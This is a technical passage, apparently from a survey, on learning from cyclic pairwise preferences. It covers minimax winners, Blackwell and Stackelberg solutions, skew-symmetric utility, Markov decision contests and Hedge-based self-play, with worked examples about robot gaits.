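Corne and Knowles worry that the method may merge all the options into one class, leaving no basis for choosing between them. It can also merge options that a designer would want to keep apart. For example, A⁻, the slightly worse copy of A, forms a longer cycle with the three gaits, so the method puts it in their class and treats it as equal to A. Corne and Knowles avoid this by ranking only options that no other option dominates.

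They compared several such methods on problems with 5 to 20 objectives. The most successful were usually variants of average ranking, which is a Borda count with the objectives as voters. But they judged each method by how well it helped a search algorithm approximate the Pareto front, and a ranking that guides a search well may not pick the option a judge would call best. Average ranking also ties the three gaits again, since each comes first, second and third once.

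### The minimax winner

The minimax winner is a lottery over the gaits. Its definition uses a game in which two players each secretly pick a gait. If the first picks x and the second picks y, the second pays the first M(x, y), and a negative amount means the first pays the second. The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss. It is also symmetric, because M(x, y) = −M(y, x) puts both players in the same position.

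The players may also pick at random. If p and q are lotteries, the average payment is

M(p, q) = Σ p(x) q(y) M(x, y)

where the sum runs over all pairs of gaits. A minimax winner is a lottery p with M(p, y) ≥ 0 for every gait y. No lottery can beat it on average either, because the margin against a lottery is an average of margins against single gaits. If both players use p, neither can gain by switching, so p is an equilibrium of the game. Voting theorists call p a maximal lottery. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, attribute the proposal to Peter Fishburn (1984) and an earlier version to Germain Kreweras (1965).

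A minimax winner always exists when the number of options is finite. This follows from von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, but there is also a short direct proof for symmetric games. Each lottery p has a list of average margins, one against each gait. Suppose there is no minimax winner, so that every list contains a negative number. The lists form a closed, bounded and convex set, which has no point in common with the set of lists that contain no negative numbers. A plane therefore separates the two sets, which means that some weights, none of them negative and not all zero, give every lottery's list a negative weighted total. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are themselves a lottery q, and M(p, q) < 0 for every p, including q itself. But every lottery has a margin of zero against itself, because M(x, y) and M(y, x) cancel. This contradiction proves that a minimax winner exists. For infinitely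 many policies, Swamy and colleagues use a more general minimax theorem, which requires the set of policies to be convex and compact.

For the three gaits, the lottery must include all of them. A single gait loses to another gait, and a lottery over two gaits loses on average to the better of the two. Each gait in the lottery must also have an average margin of exactly zero against it. None can have a positive one, and their average, weighted by the lottery's own probabilities, is M(p, p) = 0. If a, b and c are the probabilities of A, B and C, then

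−0.2b + 0.5c = 0
0.2a − 0.3c = 0
−0.5a + 0.3b = 0

The first equation gives b = 2.5c and the second gives a = 1.5c. Since the probabilities add up to 1, 5c = 1, so the minimax winner uses A 30% of the time, B 50% and C 20%. The margins against it are:

| Gait | Contribution from A (30%) | From B (50%) | From C (20%) | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.06 | 0 | −0.06 | 0 |
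| C | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of each gait equals the margin between the other two. B gets the highest probability even though A has the highest average margin. A beats C so heavily that a lottery that includes C must also include a lot of B, which beats A, or A would beat the lottery on average. Pásztor and colleagues derive the same pattern for three groups of annotators whose pooled preferences form a cycle.

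With more options, linear programming finds the lottery exactly, in time polynomial in the size of the table of margins (*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, 2023). If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it a probability of 100%.

*Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015), a paper on learning from pairwise comparisons, measured how often the definitions agree. In its collection of preference tables, a Copeland winner was among the options in the minimax lottery 99.9% of the time, and a Borda winner was in the lottery 78% of the time. Copeland and Borda winners overlapped only 51% of the time.

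### Dominated behaviours

A lottery that sometimes chose A⁻ when A was available would be hard to defend. The minimax winner never does this if the margins meet two conditions:

- Raising an option's score on a feature never lowers its margin against any other option.
- An option that Pareto-dominates another has a positive margin over it.

To prove this, suppose that x dominates y but a minimax winner p gives y a positive probability. Since y is in the lottery, M(y, p) = 0. x does at least as well as y against every option in the lottery, by the first condition, and strictly better against y itself, because M(x, y) > 0 by the second condition and M(y, y) = 0. Since y has a positive probability, M(x, p) > M(y, p) = 0. So x beats p on average, which is impossible for a minimax winner.

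The majority rule meets both conditions if every feature has a positive weight. The lexicographic semiorder, which ignores small differences in speed, meets only the first. Two gaits with the same stability and speeds of 0.6 and 0.5 tie under the semiorder, so the lottery may include the slower one.

The dominant-feature rule meets neither condition. Under this rule, a walker that scores (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) beats one that scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.8), so if these are the only two options, the minimax winner always uses the first. The first condition fails because raising the poor walker's height score to 0.3 changes its label from "stable" to "high", which turns its win into a tie. Finding the minimax winner under this rule therefore does not guarantee sensible walking.

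### Keeping the features separate

All the definitions so far use a single margin for each pair. In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) instead ask people to compare options on each feature separately. A lottery's score on a feature against a given opponent is then the probability that it is preferred on that feature, with a tie counting as half.

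The designer specifies which combinations of scores are acceptable, for example at least 40% on both comfort and speed. Bhatia and colleagues call this the target set. Their Blackwell winner, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, is the lottery whose scores come closest to the target set against its worst opponent:

minimise over p: the largest distance, over all opponents q, from the scores of p against q to the target set

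If the target is a weighted average score of at least one half, the Blackwell winner is the minimax winner for those weights. With weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, that winner is again the 30/50/20 lottery. Other target sets give lotteries that no choice of weights can single out.

Suppose the designer asks for at least 40% on every feature. Only A matches A's height, so a lottery's height score against A is half of A's share. Likewise, its speed score against B is half of B's share, and its stability score against C is half of C's share. If the designer measures distance from the target by the shortfall on the worst feature, the best lottery uses each gait a third of the time. Its lowest score is 17%, so it misses the target. A designer who cares more about height could ask for 25% on height, 15% on speed and 10% on stability. The only lottery that achieves this uses A 50% of the time, B 30%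 and C 20%.

The designer still has to decide how to trade off the features, but does so by setting targets instead of weights. Bhatia and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could choose a good target set. If the target set is convex, finding the winner is a convex optimisation problem. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the number of options and in proportion to the number of features.

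Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea with simulated driving. Fifty people compared five driving policies on aggressiveness, predictability, speed, conservativeness and collision risk, and also said which they would rather ride with. One policy beat all the others overall, so it was the minimax winner. The researchers then computed Blackwell winners, which were mixtures of the policies, for two target sets fixed in advance, and 41 people compared these mixtures with the original policies. For the first mixture, 71% preferred the overall favourite. The second mixture used the favourite 31% of the time and the runner-up 65%, and 66% preferred it to the favourite.

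This is modest evidence for the Blackwell winner. The second result has a one-sided p-value of 0.03, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing two mixtures. The mixtures also redrew the driving policy every 18 time steps, and most drives lasted 80 steps, so people judged blends of several policies rather than single policies drawn at random. People may like such a blend better than any of the five original policies, and a minimax winner computed from those policies could not have taken this into account.

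### A second policy that answers the first

Pásztor and colleagues propose a solution that need not involve chance. One policy, the leader, commits to a behaviour. A second, the follower, takes this behaviour as input and responds with one that the judge prefers. The leader chooses the behaviour that loses by the least to the follower's response. They call this a Stackelberg solution, after the economist who studied games in which one player moves first.

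A's worst defeat is by 0.2, B's by 0.3 and C's by 0.5. The leader therefore picks A, and the follower responds with B. Voting theorists call the leader's method the Simpson–Kramer rule. Here it selects the Borda winner, the option with the highest average margin, but it does not always do so. If speed and stability swap weights, A still has the smallest worst defeat, but C becomes the Borda winner.

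Pásztor and colleagues see the follower mainly as a way to serve users with different tastes. Suppose three equally large groups each have a transitive ranking, and their pooled preferences form an evenly balanced cycle of three options. A user who draws repeatedly from the minimax lottery has a 56% chance of seeing their favourite option within two draws and a 70% chance within three. If the follower instead responds to the previous option each time, the chances are 67% and 100%, because it moves through the whole cycle. With three options, a program that never showed the same one twice would do equally well. The follower would be more useful where there are too many responses to list.

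They trained a small language model in both roles and scored it with the preference model used in training. The leader did about as well as a model trained towards the minimax winner (50.3% to 49.7%), and the follower's revised answers beat that model's answers 59.4% of the time. Having a second attempt does not alone explain the follower's gain, because when the model trained towards the minimax winner revised its own answers, the revisions won only 49.3% of the time. In a larger experiment, the follower did better than the leader on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark but was less accurate on a test of following checkable instructions (62% to 72%).

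### A lottery gives each user one behaviour

Nothing beats the 30/50/20 lottery itself, but once the robot draws a gait, another gait beats the one drawn. Pásztor and colleagues object that randomness is undesirable where consistency and reliability matter.

In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) accept that a lottery for the US presidency would be highly controversial. They think a lottery is more acceptable when a group decides repeatedly, such as co-workers choosing where to have lunch each day. A robot that makes a thousand runs will use A about 300 times, B about 500 and C about 200, so the lottery describes its overall behaviour well. This argument does not apply to someone who will see the robot walk only once.

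They add that the minimax winner is a lottery only when there is no Condorcet winner, and that most real elections seem to have one. In simulations, the lottery contained fewer than four options on average, even with 30 to choose from. But elections usually have few candidates, while a learning agent can produce thousands of trajectories. A Condorcet winner is rare among that many randomly ranked trajectories, so an agent might need a lottery far more often than an electorate would.

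A developer can also use the lottery to draw up a shortlist. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, treat every option with a positive probability as a winner. For the gaits, this gives A, B and C, the same set as the favour relation. If A⁻ were added, the lottery would leave it out, unlike the favour relation.

### Why not pick a single gait by rule?

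A developer could avoid chance by using the Borda or Copeland winner and some fixed way to break ties. But *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) points out that copies of an option can change both winners. This matters in reinforcement learning, where many policies may behave identically. The table shows what happens when the developer adds an exact copy of B, or the slightly worse copy B⁻:

| Options | Copeland winner | Borda winner | Minimax winner |
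|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | three-way tie | A | A 30%, B 50%, C 20% |
| with an exact copy of B | C | A and C tie | A 30%, B and its copy 50% together, C 20% |
| with B⁻ | B and C tie | B | A 30%, B 50%, C 20% |

The minimax winner has another useful property, called population consistency. If the same lottery is a minimax winner for two groups of raters, it is also one for the combined group. The combined margins are weighted averages of the two groups' margins, so no option can beat the lottery on average. The same holds when two lists of features are combined.

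Brandl and Brandt prove that no deterministic rule can both satisfy population consistency and ignore copies in this way. They also prove that, among rules meeting some mild conditions, only the minimax winner satisfies both population consistency and a stronger requirement about copies. The stronger requirement is that similar options divide their joint probability as they would if they were the only options. The uniqueness proof assumes an unlimited supply of possible options; with a limited supply, some other rules also qualify.

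These results are a good reason to use a lottery if near-copies of options are common or a developer will merge datasets. They matter less to someone choosing once among three very different gaits. They also don't cover copies of features, so a designer who lists speed twice still changes the weights and therefore the lottery.

### Small changes can move the weights

The minimax winner can change abruptly when the margins change slightly. In the table below, height gains weight at the expense of stability:

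| Weight of height | Weight of speed | Weight of stability | A | B | C | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.42 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.38 |
| 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 30% | 68% | 2% | 0.35 |
| 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |

Putting more weight on height at first makes the robot walk lower. As A's margin over C grows, the lottery replaces C with B, the lowest gait, which still narrowly beats A. Once height has more than half the weight, A beats both other gaits and the lottery always picks it. With the separate targets of Bhatia and colleagues, by contrast, a higher height target requires using A more.

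Random dictatorship is another lottery that changes smoothly. It picks a feature with probability equal to its weight and uses the best gait for that feature. Here it gives A 40%, B 35% and C 25%. But it isn't a minimax winner, since the judge prefers A to it by an average margin of 0.055.

One reply to the objection is that an outdated lottery still does nearly as well as the new one. On average, no option can beat the old lottery by more than the largest change in any margin. Between the last two rows of the table, no margin changes by more than 0.04. If the developer keeps the lottery from the third row after the change, A beats it by only 0.028. The judge would hardly notice this loss, even though the two lotteries make the robot behave in visibly different ways.

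Ma and colleagues make the lottery itself more stable by adding a penalty to the game. A suitable penalty ensures that there is exactly one equilibrium and that its probabilities change at most in proportion to the margins. For example, a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared probabilities discourages putting everything on one gait. The third row then becomes 40% A and 60% B, and the fourth becomes 60% A and 40% B. The lottery now changes much less between these rows, and in each case the best single gait beats it by only 0.008. But the robot uses B in 40% of its runs even when A beats both other gaits. A weaker penalty would reduce this share but allow larger jumps.

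### Compromise behaviours

A compromise that is best on no feature may also seem better than a lottery over specialised gaits. Suppose the robot learns a fourth gait, G = (0.51, 0.65, 0.51). G beats A on speed and stability, B on height and stability, and C on height and speed. It is a Condorcet winner, so the minimax winner always uses G. Random dictatorship would never use it, because G is not the best on any feature.

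The objection is stronger if G is slightly worse, with scores of (0.49, 0.65, 0.48). G still beats A by 0.2 but now loses to B by 0.2 and to C by 0.3. Its average margin against the 30/50/20 lottery is −0.1, so the minimax winner does not use G. Yet G scores higher on every feature than the lottery's averages of 0.42 for height, 0.62 for speed and 0.46 for stability. G is also more stable than A, which the lottery uses in 30% of runs and which has a stability of 0.1.

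This does not contradict the result about dominated behaviours, because no single gait in the lottery is worse than G on every feature. It happens because the majority rule counts how often G wins on each feature and ignores by how much. Any weighted sum of the scores would rank G above the lottery. So a designer who finds the lottery clearly worse than G has reason to reject not only randomness but also the majority rule as a description of what they want.

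## Comparing moments, whole trajectories or policies

The compromise gait G = (0.49, 0.65, 0.48) loses to the 30/50/20 lottery over A, B and C because the judge compares single runs and then averages the results. A judge who averaged the features first would prefer G, which beats the lottery's average on all three features. The choice of what to compare can also determine whether preferences cycle, even with only one feature.

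### A cycle with one feature

Suppose a robot earns one unit of reward per kilometre and each run lasts an hour. The total reward of a run, called its return, then equals the robot's average speed in kilometres per hour. Policies U, V and W each produce three possible returns with equal probability:

| Policy | Possible returns | Average |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| V | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| W | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

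The judge always prefers the run with the higher return, so preferences between runs are transitive. Suppose the judge compares policies by preferring the one more likely to get the higher return when each runs once. U and V have nine equally likely pairs of returns. U wins the three pairs in which it gets 9 and the two in which it gets 2 or 4 and V gets 1, so it beats V with probability 5/9. V beats W and W beats U with the same probability, so the preferences between policies form a cycle with a margin of 1/9 at each step (5/9 against 4/9).

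A judge who compares expected returns is indifferent between the three policies, so the cycle disappears.

*Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility* (Gilbert and Spanjaard, 2017) gives a similar example with dice that Martin Gardner described in 1970. Die A has the faces 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, die B has 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6, and die C has 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5. A beats B with probability 25/36, B beats C with probability 21/36, and C beats A with probability 21/36. All three dice average 3.5.

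Being more likely to win is sometimes exactly the right goal. Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*, consider a car in a race against the clock. Finishing is better than being eliminated for leaving the track, and finishing sooner is better than finishing later. A designer who used ordinary rewards would have to pick a penalty for elimination. Gilbert and colleagues instead trained a policy to be more likely to win than any rival on the same track, and compared it with policies trained on three penalties:

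| Training goal | Eliminated | Average finishing time | Winning policy beats it | Winning policy loses to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely to win | 41% | 5.29 | – | – |
| Penalty of 10 | 48% | 4.34 | 37% | 36% |
| Penalty of 25 | 31% | 7.14 | 48% | 34% |
| Penalty of 40 | 26% | 9.09 | 54% | 34% |

The policy trained to win clearly beat the two more cautious policies but only matched the policy trained on a penalty of 10. A designer who happened to choose that penalty would have done almost as well, so the advantage of training to win is that the designer doesn't have to find the right penalty.

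### Averaging before or after comparing

With several features, a judge can apply a rule such as majority-of-features to each pair of runs and average the verdicts, as in the definition of the minimax winner. The judge can also average each policy's scores and then apply the rule once, to the averages. Both methods give the same answer if the rule is a weighted sum, but they can give opposite answers under the majority rule. With weights of 0.4 for height, 0.35 for speed and 0.25 for stability, G loses to the 30/50/20 lottery by 0.1 if the judge compares runs, and wins by the maximum margin of 1 if the judge compares averages.

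Averaging the scores before comparing them removes the cycle between U, V and W, but not the one between A, B and C. A policy that always uses gait A has A's scores as its averages, so B still beats it.

Averaging first also means that every lottery over the three gaits loses to another one. Moving a little probability from a gait the lottery uses to the gait that beats it changes the averages in the same direction as a complete switch would, so the new lottery is better on two features and worse on one. For example, moving 2% of the runs from B to C changes the averages of the 30/50/20 lottery from (0.42, 0.62, 0.46) to (0.428, 0.604, 0.468). The new lottery has higher average height and stability, and wins by 0.3.

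The proof that a minimax winner exists therefore depends on comparing outcomes before averaging, because it requires the margin of a lottery to be the average of the margins of its outcomes. A majority vote on average scores does not have this property. People who compare pairs of video clips also judge one run against another, so their answers fit the method that compares before averaging.

### Fishburn's skew-symmetric utility

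Peter Fishburn developed a general theory of preferences formed by comparing outcomes first and then averaging the results. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) credits him with introducing skew-symmetric bilinear utility in 1982 and working out exactly which preferences it can represent. "Skew-symmetric" means that the margin between two options changes sign when they are swapped, and "bilinear" means that a lottery's margin is the average of its outcomes' margins.

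Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, Fishburn's requires neither transitivity nor independence. Gilbert and Spanjaard illustrate the failure of independence with a version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. But they also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, although the second choice only adds a 75% chance of getting nothing to each option in the first. A skew-symmetric utility can represent both preferences, which no expected utility can do.

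If the preferences must also be transitive, what remains is weighted utility, with the margin

M(x, y) = u(x)w(y) − u(y)w(x)

where w is always positive. Option x then beats y exactly when u(x)/w(x) is greater than u(y)/w(y), so the ratio ranks the options. This is the rotation score of the two-dimensional General Preference Model with u and w as the coordinates.

### Comparing final states

Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues (2015), in *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions*, applied this theory to problems in which an agent acts for a limited number of steps. They treated the problem as a game and gave an algorithm that computes an optimal policy, which may be randomised. In the 2016 version, the agent does not know in advance how its actions affect the environment.

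The 2016 version compares only the final states of two runs. To find a best reply to a given policy, the agent solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which only final states give reward. The reward for reaching a final state is its average margin against the final states the given policy reaches. Since ordinary problems have deterministic optimal policies, every policy has a deterministic best reply. An optimal policy for the original comparison problem may still need to mix several deterministic policies.

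Gardner's dice illustrate such a mixture. The agent first decides whether to throw the 4s die. If not, it chooses between the other two. The optimal policy throws the 4s die with probability 3/13, the 3s die with probability 3/13 and the 2-and-5 die with probability 7/13. The agent can draw a die with these probabilities before the run and stick to it, or it can randomize at each decision, choosing the 4s die with probability 3/13 at the first and, if it reaches the second, the 3s die with probability 3/10. Both methods produce the same probability distribution over final numbers, so they are equally good.

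The method can account for events earlier in a run only if the final state records them. To compare the three gaits over a whole run, the state would have to include running totals of height, speed and stability. Gilbert and colleagues note that step-by-step rewards can be included in this way by adding states.

### One gait per run or several within a run

A judge can also compare a random moment from a run of each policy. The numbers for U, V and W illustrate how this differs from comparing whole runs. They could be speeds that stay constant within a run but vary between runs, or speeds at which the robot spends equal time in every run.

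| What the judge compares | Speed varies between runs | Speed varies within each run |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at random moments | cycle | cycle |
| Average speeds of whole runs | cycle | three-way tie |
| Average speeds of policies | three-way tie | three-way tie |

When the speed varies within each run, every run has an average speed of 5, so the judge who compares whole runs has no preference. The judge who compares moments still sees U moving faster than V with probability 5/9.

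The choice also changes what an agent should do about the cycle of gaits. Suppose each gait has its usual scores at every moment and changing gait carries no penalty. One robot picks a gait at random for each run, with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20% for A, B and C. Another divides its time in every run among the three gaits in the same proportions.

If the judge compares moments, the two robots are equally good, and nothing beats either of them. If the judge compares the average scores of whole runs, only the robot that draws one gait per run is unbeaten. The other robot scores (0.42, 0.62, 0.46) in every run, so it beats A by 0.2 but loses to B by 0.2 and to C by 0.3.

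When whole runs are compared, a policy may therefore need memory. A robot that picks a gait at random at the start has to remember its choice, unless the state already shows it. If it picked a new gait at random at every step, its long runs would all have nearly the same averages, and B and C would beat it. Swamy and colleagues define their problem in terms of whole-run comparisons and allow policies that depend on the full history. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that nobody had shown how well policies without memory do in such problems.

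Comparing moments also removes one objection to lotteries, that each user sees only one behaviour. A person who watches a single long run sees all three gaits in the intended proportions. But this person may strongly dislike a robot that keeps changing gait, and the changes do not affect a comparison of single moments unless the state or the action reveals them.

### The Markov decision contest

Colaço Carr and colleagues compare moments using a model they call the Markov decision contest. Like an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, it has states, actions and probabilities of moving from one state to another, but it replaces the reward function with a margin M((s, a), (s′, a′)) between any two state-action pairs.

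The model judges a policy by its occupancy measure x(s, a), the share of time it spends in each state-action pair in the long run. The average margin between two policies with occupancy measures x and x′ is

Σ x(s, a) x′(s′, a′) M((s, a), (s′, a′))

where the sum runs over all pairs of state-action pairs. A policy is optimal if this number is at least zero against every other policy, including policies with memory (as long as their shares of time settle down in the long run). If the margins are differences in reward, the formula gives the difference in average reward, and an optimal policy is one that earns the most reward per step.

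Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that there is an optimal policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the problem is unichain. This means that each deterministic policy that depends only on the current state has a single set of states that it eventually enters and keeps revisiting, wherever it starts.

The proof rests on the fact that the average margin depends on a policy only through its occupancy measure. The occupancy measure of any policy, with or without memory, must balance. The share of time in a state equals the rate at which the agent arrives there:

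Σ x(s′, a′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

The left-hand sum is over the actions a′ in state s′, and the right-hand sum is over all state-action pairs. Conversely, a policy without memory can reproduce any shares that balance. In each state, it chooses every action with the probability

x(s, a) / (total share of time in s)

A policy without memory can therefore achieve any shares that a policy with memory can. The balanced shares also form a closed and convex set, so the minimax theorem guarantees that an optimal policy exists.

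In a contest with one state and three actions, A, B and C, a policy without memory must be random to be optimal. If it is deterministic, it has to use the same action forever, and another action beats it. It can instead draw A, B or C at each step with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. A policy with memory can spend the same shares of time on each action without randomness, by repeating a cycle of three steps of A, five of B and two of C. Both of these policies are optimal.

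In an ordinary problem, some deterministic policy without memory is optimal, because every possible occupancy measure is a weighted average of those of deterministic policies, and a weighted average can't earn more reward than the best policy in it. But in a contest, each deterministic policy may lose to another, while a mixture of them loses to none.

### Why the theorem needs the unichain condition

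Suppose the state is the robot's current gait, and at each step the robot keeps its gait or changes to another. The unichain condition fails because, under a policy that never changes gait, the robot stays forever in A, B or C, depending on where it starts.

In this case, memory can help. Suppose the robot starts in gait A, and the judge prefers any moment of steady walking to a moment when the robot changes gait. A policy with memory can use A for 3 steps, B for 5 and C for 2, then A for 6, B for 10 and C for 4, then A for 9, B for 15 and C for 6, and so on. The shares of time it spends in A, B and C approach 30%, 50% and 20%, and the share it spends changing gait falls to zero, so no policy beats it.

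No policy without memory does as well. If it keeps changing gait, it does so at a steady rate and loses to the policy with memory. If it stops changing, it settles permanently on A, or on either B or C with some probability of each, and another policy beats it in either case. The loss can be very small, however, because a policy without memory can change gait very rarely.

Colaço Carr and colleagues mention that adding a small chance of returning to the start from every state restores the condition. Every policy then keeps coming back to the same states, and the theorem applies.

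### Solving the contest with a linear program

Solving a game by linear programming usually involves one variable for each deterministic policy. With 100 states and 3 actions, there are 3¹⁰⁰ such policies, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid this by working directly with the shares of time.

The usual program for an ordinary problem maximises the average reward Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), with three kinds of constraint: the shares balance, they add up to one, and none is negative. The program for a contest keeps these constraints and maximises a new variable κ, the average margin that the policy is guaranteed against every rival. It also has a variable h(s) for each state and a constraint for each state-action pair (s′, a′) that a rival could use:

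Σ x(s, a) M((s, a), (s′, a′)) + Σ P(s″ | s′, a′) h(s″) − h(s′) ≥ κ

The first sum is the policy's average margin against that pair. The h terms are needed because the policy doesn't have to do well against every pair separately. A rival may have to pass through weak states to reach a strong one, and h carries the advantage from one state to the next.

The constraints are enough because multiplying each one by the share of time a rival spends in (s′, a′), then adding the results, shows that the average margin against that rival is at least κ. The h terms cancel in this sum because the rival arrives in each state as often as it is there. Since both sides have the same options, the best possible κ is always zero. With only one state, the h terms cancel immediately, leaving the program that finds the 30/50/20 lottery.

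If |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, the sizes are:

| | Ordinary problem | Contest | Contest with 100 states and 3 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | \|S\|\|A\| | \|S\|\|A\| + \|S\| + 1 | 401 |
| Constraints | \|S\|\|A\| + \|S\| + 1 | 2\|S\|\|A\| + \|S\| + 1 | 701 |

A computer can therefore solve a contest exactly in time polynomial in the number of state-action pairs, as it can for an ordinary problem. Colaço Carr and colleagues find this surprising because contests are more general. Exact solutions are still impractical when the number of states is very large.

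They also write that nobody had yet published results on the complexity of reinforcement learning with pairwise preferences. But Gilbert and Spanjaard had settled a closely related question for decision trees, which lay out every possible sequence of decisions and chance events. They used a linear program to show that the best plan can be found in polynomial time if plans may include random choices, but finding the deterministic plan whose worst defeat is smallest is NP-hard.

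The hardness proof turns a logic puzzle into a decision tree. Each decision makes one variable true or false, and a deterministic plan avoids defeat only if its choices satisfy every condition in the puzzle. The problem remains hard when the outcomes are plain numbers and the plan more likely to get the higher number wins, as with U, V and W. Finding the best deterministic policy without memory in a Markov decision contest is also hard, because repeating such a tree forever is a contest of this kind. So allowing random choices makes the problem easier and guarantees that an unbeaten policy exists.

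Polynomial time can still be long, because the tree grows exponentially with the number of successive decisions. In Gilbert and Spanjaard's tests, the program took about 3 seconds for trees of depth 10 and 74 seconds for depth 12.

### What the contest leaves out

An occupancy measure does not record the order of events. A robot that checks the ground before each crossing and one that checks it afterwards may spend the same share of time on everything, in which case they count as equal in the contest. An occupancy measure also cannot capture a preference about a total over some period, such as covering at least a kilometre every hour, or about the worst moment of a run.

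Long-run shares are also unaffected by anything that happens only a limited number of times. Suppose a robot that falls can never get up. If some policy keeps it from ever falling, the unichain condition fails, because a robot following that policy can walk forever but would stay on the ground forever if it started there. If the robot eventually falls under every policy, the condition can hold, but then the robot spends 100% of its time on the ground in the long run whichever policy it follows. The designer can restart the robot after each fall, or use the version of the contest in Colaço Carr's master's thesis, which gives later steps less weight.

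The judge can express some of the missing preferences if the state records more. For instance, if the state marks whether the robot has checked the ground, the judge can prefer crossings that follow a check. But each yes-or-no marker can double the number of states, and the number of possible full histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. The guarantee that no memory is needed then means less, because the designer has moved the memory into the state.

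## Learning algorithms for cyclic preferences, and how they performed

A walking robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so it has too many states for the linear program that solves a Markov decision contest and must learn by trial and error instead. Most algorithms that learn this way from cyclic preferences use self-play, which rewards each behaviour according to how often the judge prefers it to the agent's recent behaviour, so the reward changes as the agent learns.

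### Self-play with three gaits

Hedge, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1995, gives a simple rule for self-play. Suppose the robot draws its gait from a lottery pₜ in round t. After each round, it multiplies the probability of every gait by a factor that depends on the gait's average margin against the current lottery, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1:

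pₜ₊₁(x) ∝ pₜ(x) × e^(η M(x, pₜ))

The learning rate η sets the size of the steps.

Take again the judge who prefers B to A by 0.2, C to B by 0.3 and A to C by 0.5, and for whom the minimax winner is 30% A, 50% B and 20% C. If the robot starts with equal probabilities, the average margins in the first round are

- A: (−0.2 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.1
- B: (0.2 − 0.3) / 3 = −0.033
- C: (−0.5 + 0.3) / 3 = −0.067

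With η = 1, the factors are 1.105, 0.967 and 0.936, and the new lottery is 36.7% A, 32.2% B and 31.1% C. The probability of A rises because A beats C heavily and loses only narrowly to B.

But as A becomes more common and C rarer, B does better, because it beats A and loses to C. B's share falls for three rounds and then starts to grow. A peaks at 51% in round 9. B overtakes it in round 13 and peaks at 73% in round 24. By then C is gaining, because it beats B. C reaches 47% in round 38, and A leads again from round 42.

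| Round | Current lottery (A, B, C) | Best gait's margin over it | Average lottery so far (A, B, C) | Best gait's margin over the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.100 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.100 |
| 10 | 50%, 39%, 11% | 0.068 | 45%, 34%, 21% | 0.040 |
| 20 | 25%, 68%, 7% | 0.080 | 41%, 45%, 14% | 0.039 |
| 30 | 11%, 64%, 25% | 0.137 | 33%, 53%, 14% | 0.022 |
| 40 | 30%, 26%, 45% | 0.171 | 29%, 50%, 21% | 0.008 |

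Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding. After 40 rounds, the average is within about a percentage point of the minimax winner, but the current lottery is easier to beat than it was at the start.

### Why the policy circles and the average does not

The current lottery, pₜ, moves away from the minimax winner, w, in every round. Closeness to w can be measured by the sum of w(x) log pₜ(x) over the gaits, which is highest when pₜ equals w. Before rescaling, a Hedge update adds η M(w, pₜ) to this sum. This term is zero because w has an average margin of zero against every lottery over these three gaits. Rescaling then divides all the probabilities by their total, which is greater than 1 whenever the gaits' average margins differ, so the sum falls. A smaller learning rate slows the drift but does not reverse it.

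The average behaves better because of a general property of Hedge. Colaço Carr and colleagues state it for any sequence of scores, as long as η times each score is between −1 and 1. After T rounds with n options, the best single option's total score exceeds Hedge's own total by at most

log(n)/η + ηTm²

where m is the largest score in size. In self-play, the scores are margins against the current lottery, and a lottery has a margin of zero against itself, so Hedge's own total is zero. The bound therefore applies directly to each gait's total margin over the whole of training. Dividing by T turns this total into the gait's margin against the average lottery:

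M(x, average) ≤ log(n)/(ηT) + ηm²

With the best choice of η, the right-hand side is 2m√(log(n)/T). For the three gaits, where m is 0.5, no gait can beat the average by more than about 0.105 after 100 rounds or 0.0105 after 10,000. The best step size η gets smaller as T grows.

### SPO: one player instead of two

The usual way to solve a zero-sum game by learning is to train two players against each other. Each runs an algorithm like Hedge, and their average strategies approach an equilibrium. This training is often unstable with neural networks, and it requires keeping both players in memory.

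Swamy and colleagues prove that an algorithm for a preference game needs to train only one player. Suppose both players start with the same policy. Because M(x, y) = −M(y, x), each option has the same average margin for either player, so both make the same update and still have the same policy in the next round. The algorithm can leave out the second player because it is always a copy of the first. If the updates involve chance, this holds only when both players use the same random numbers.

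The SPO algorithm does not require preferences to come from a scalar reward. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) also learns from comparisons between whole trajectories, but it assumes a Bradley–Terry model, which rules out cyclic preferences.

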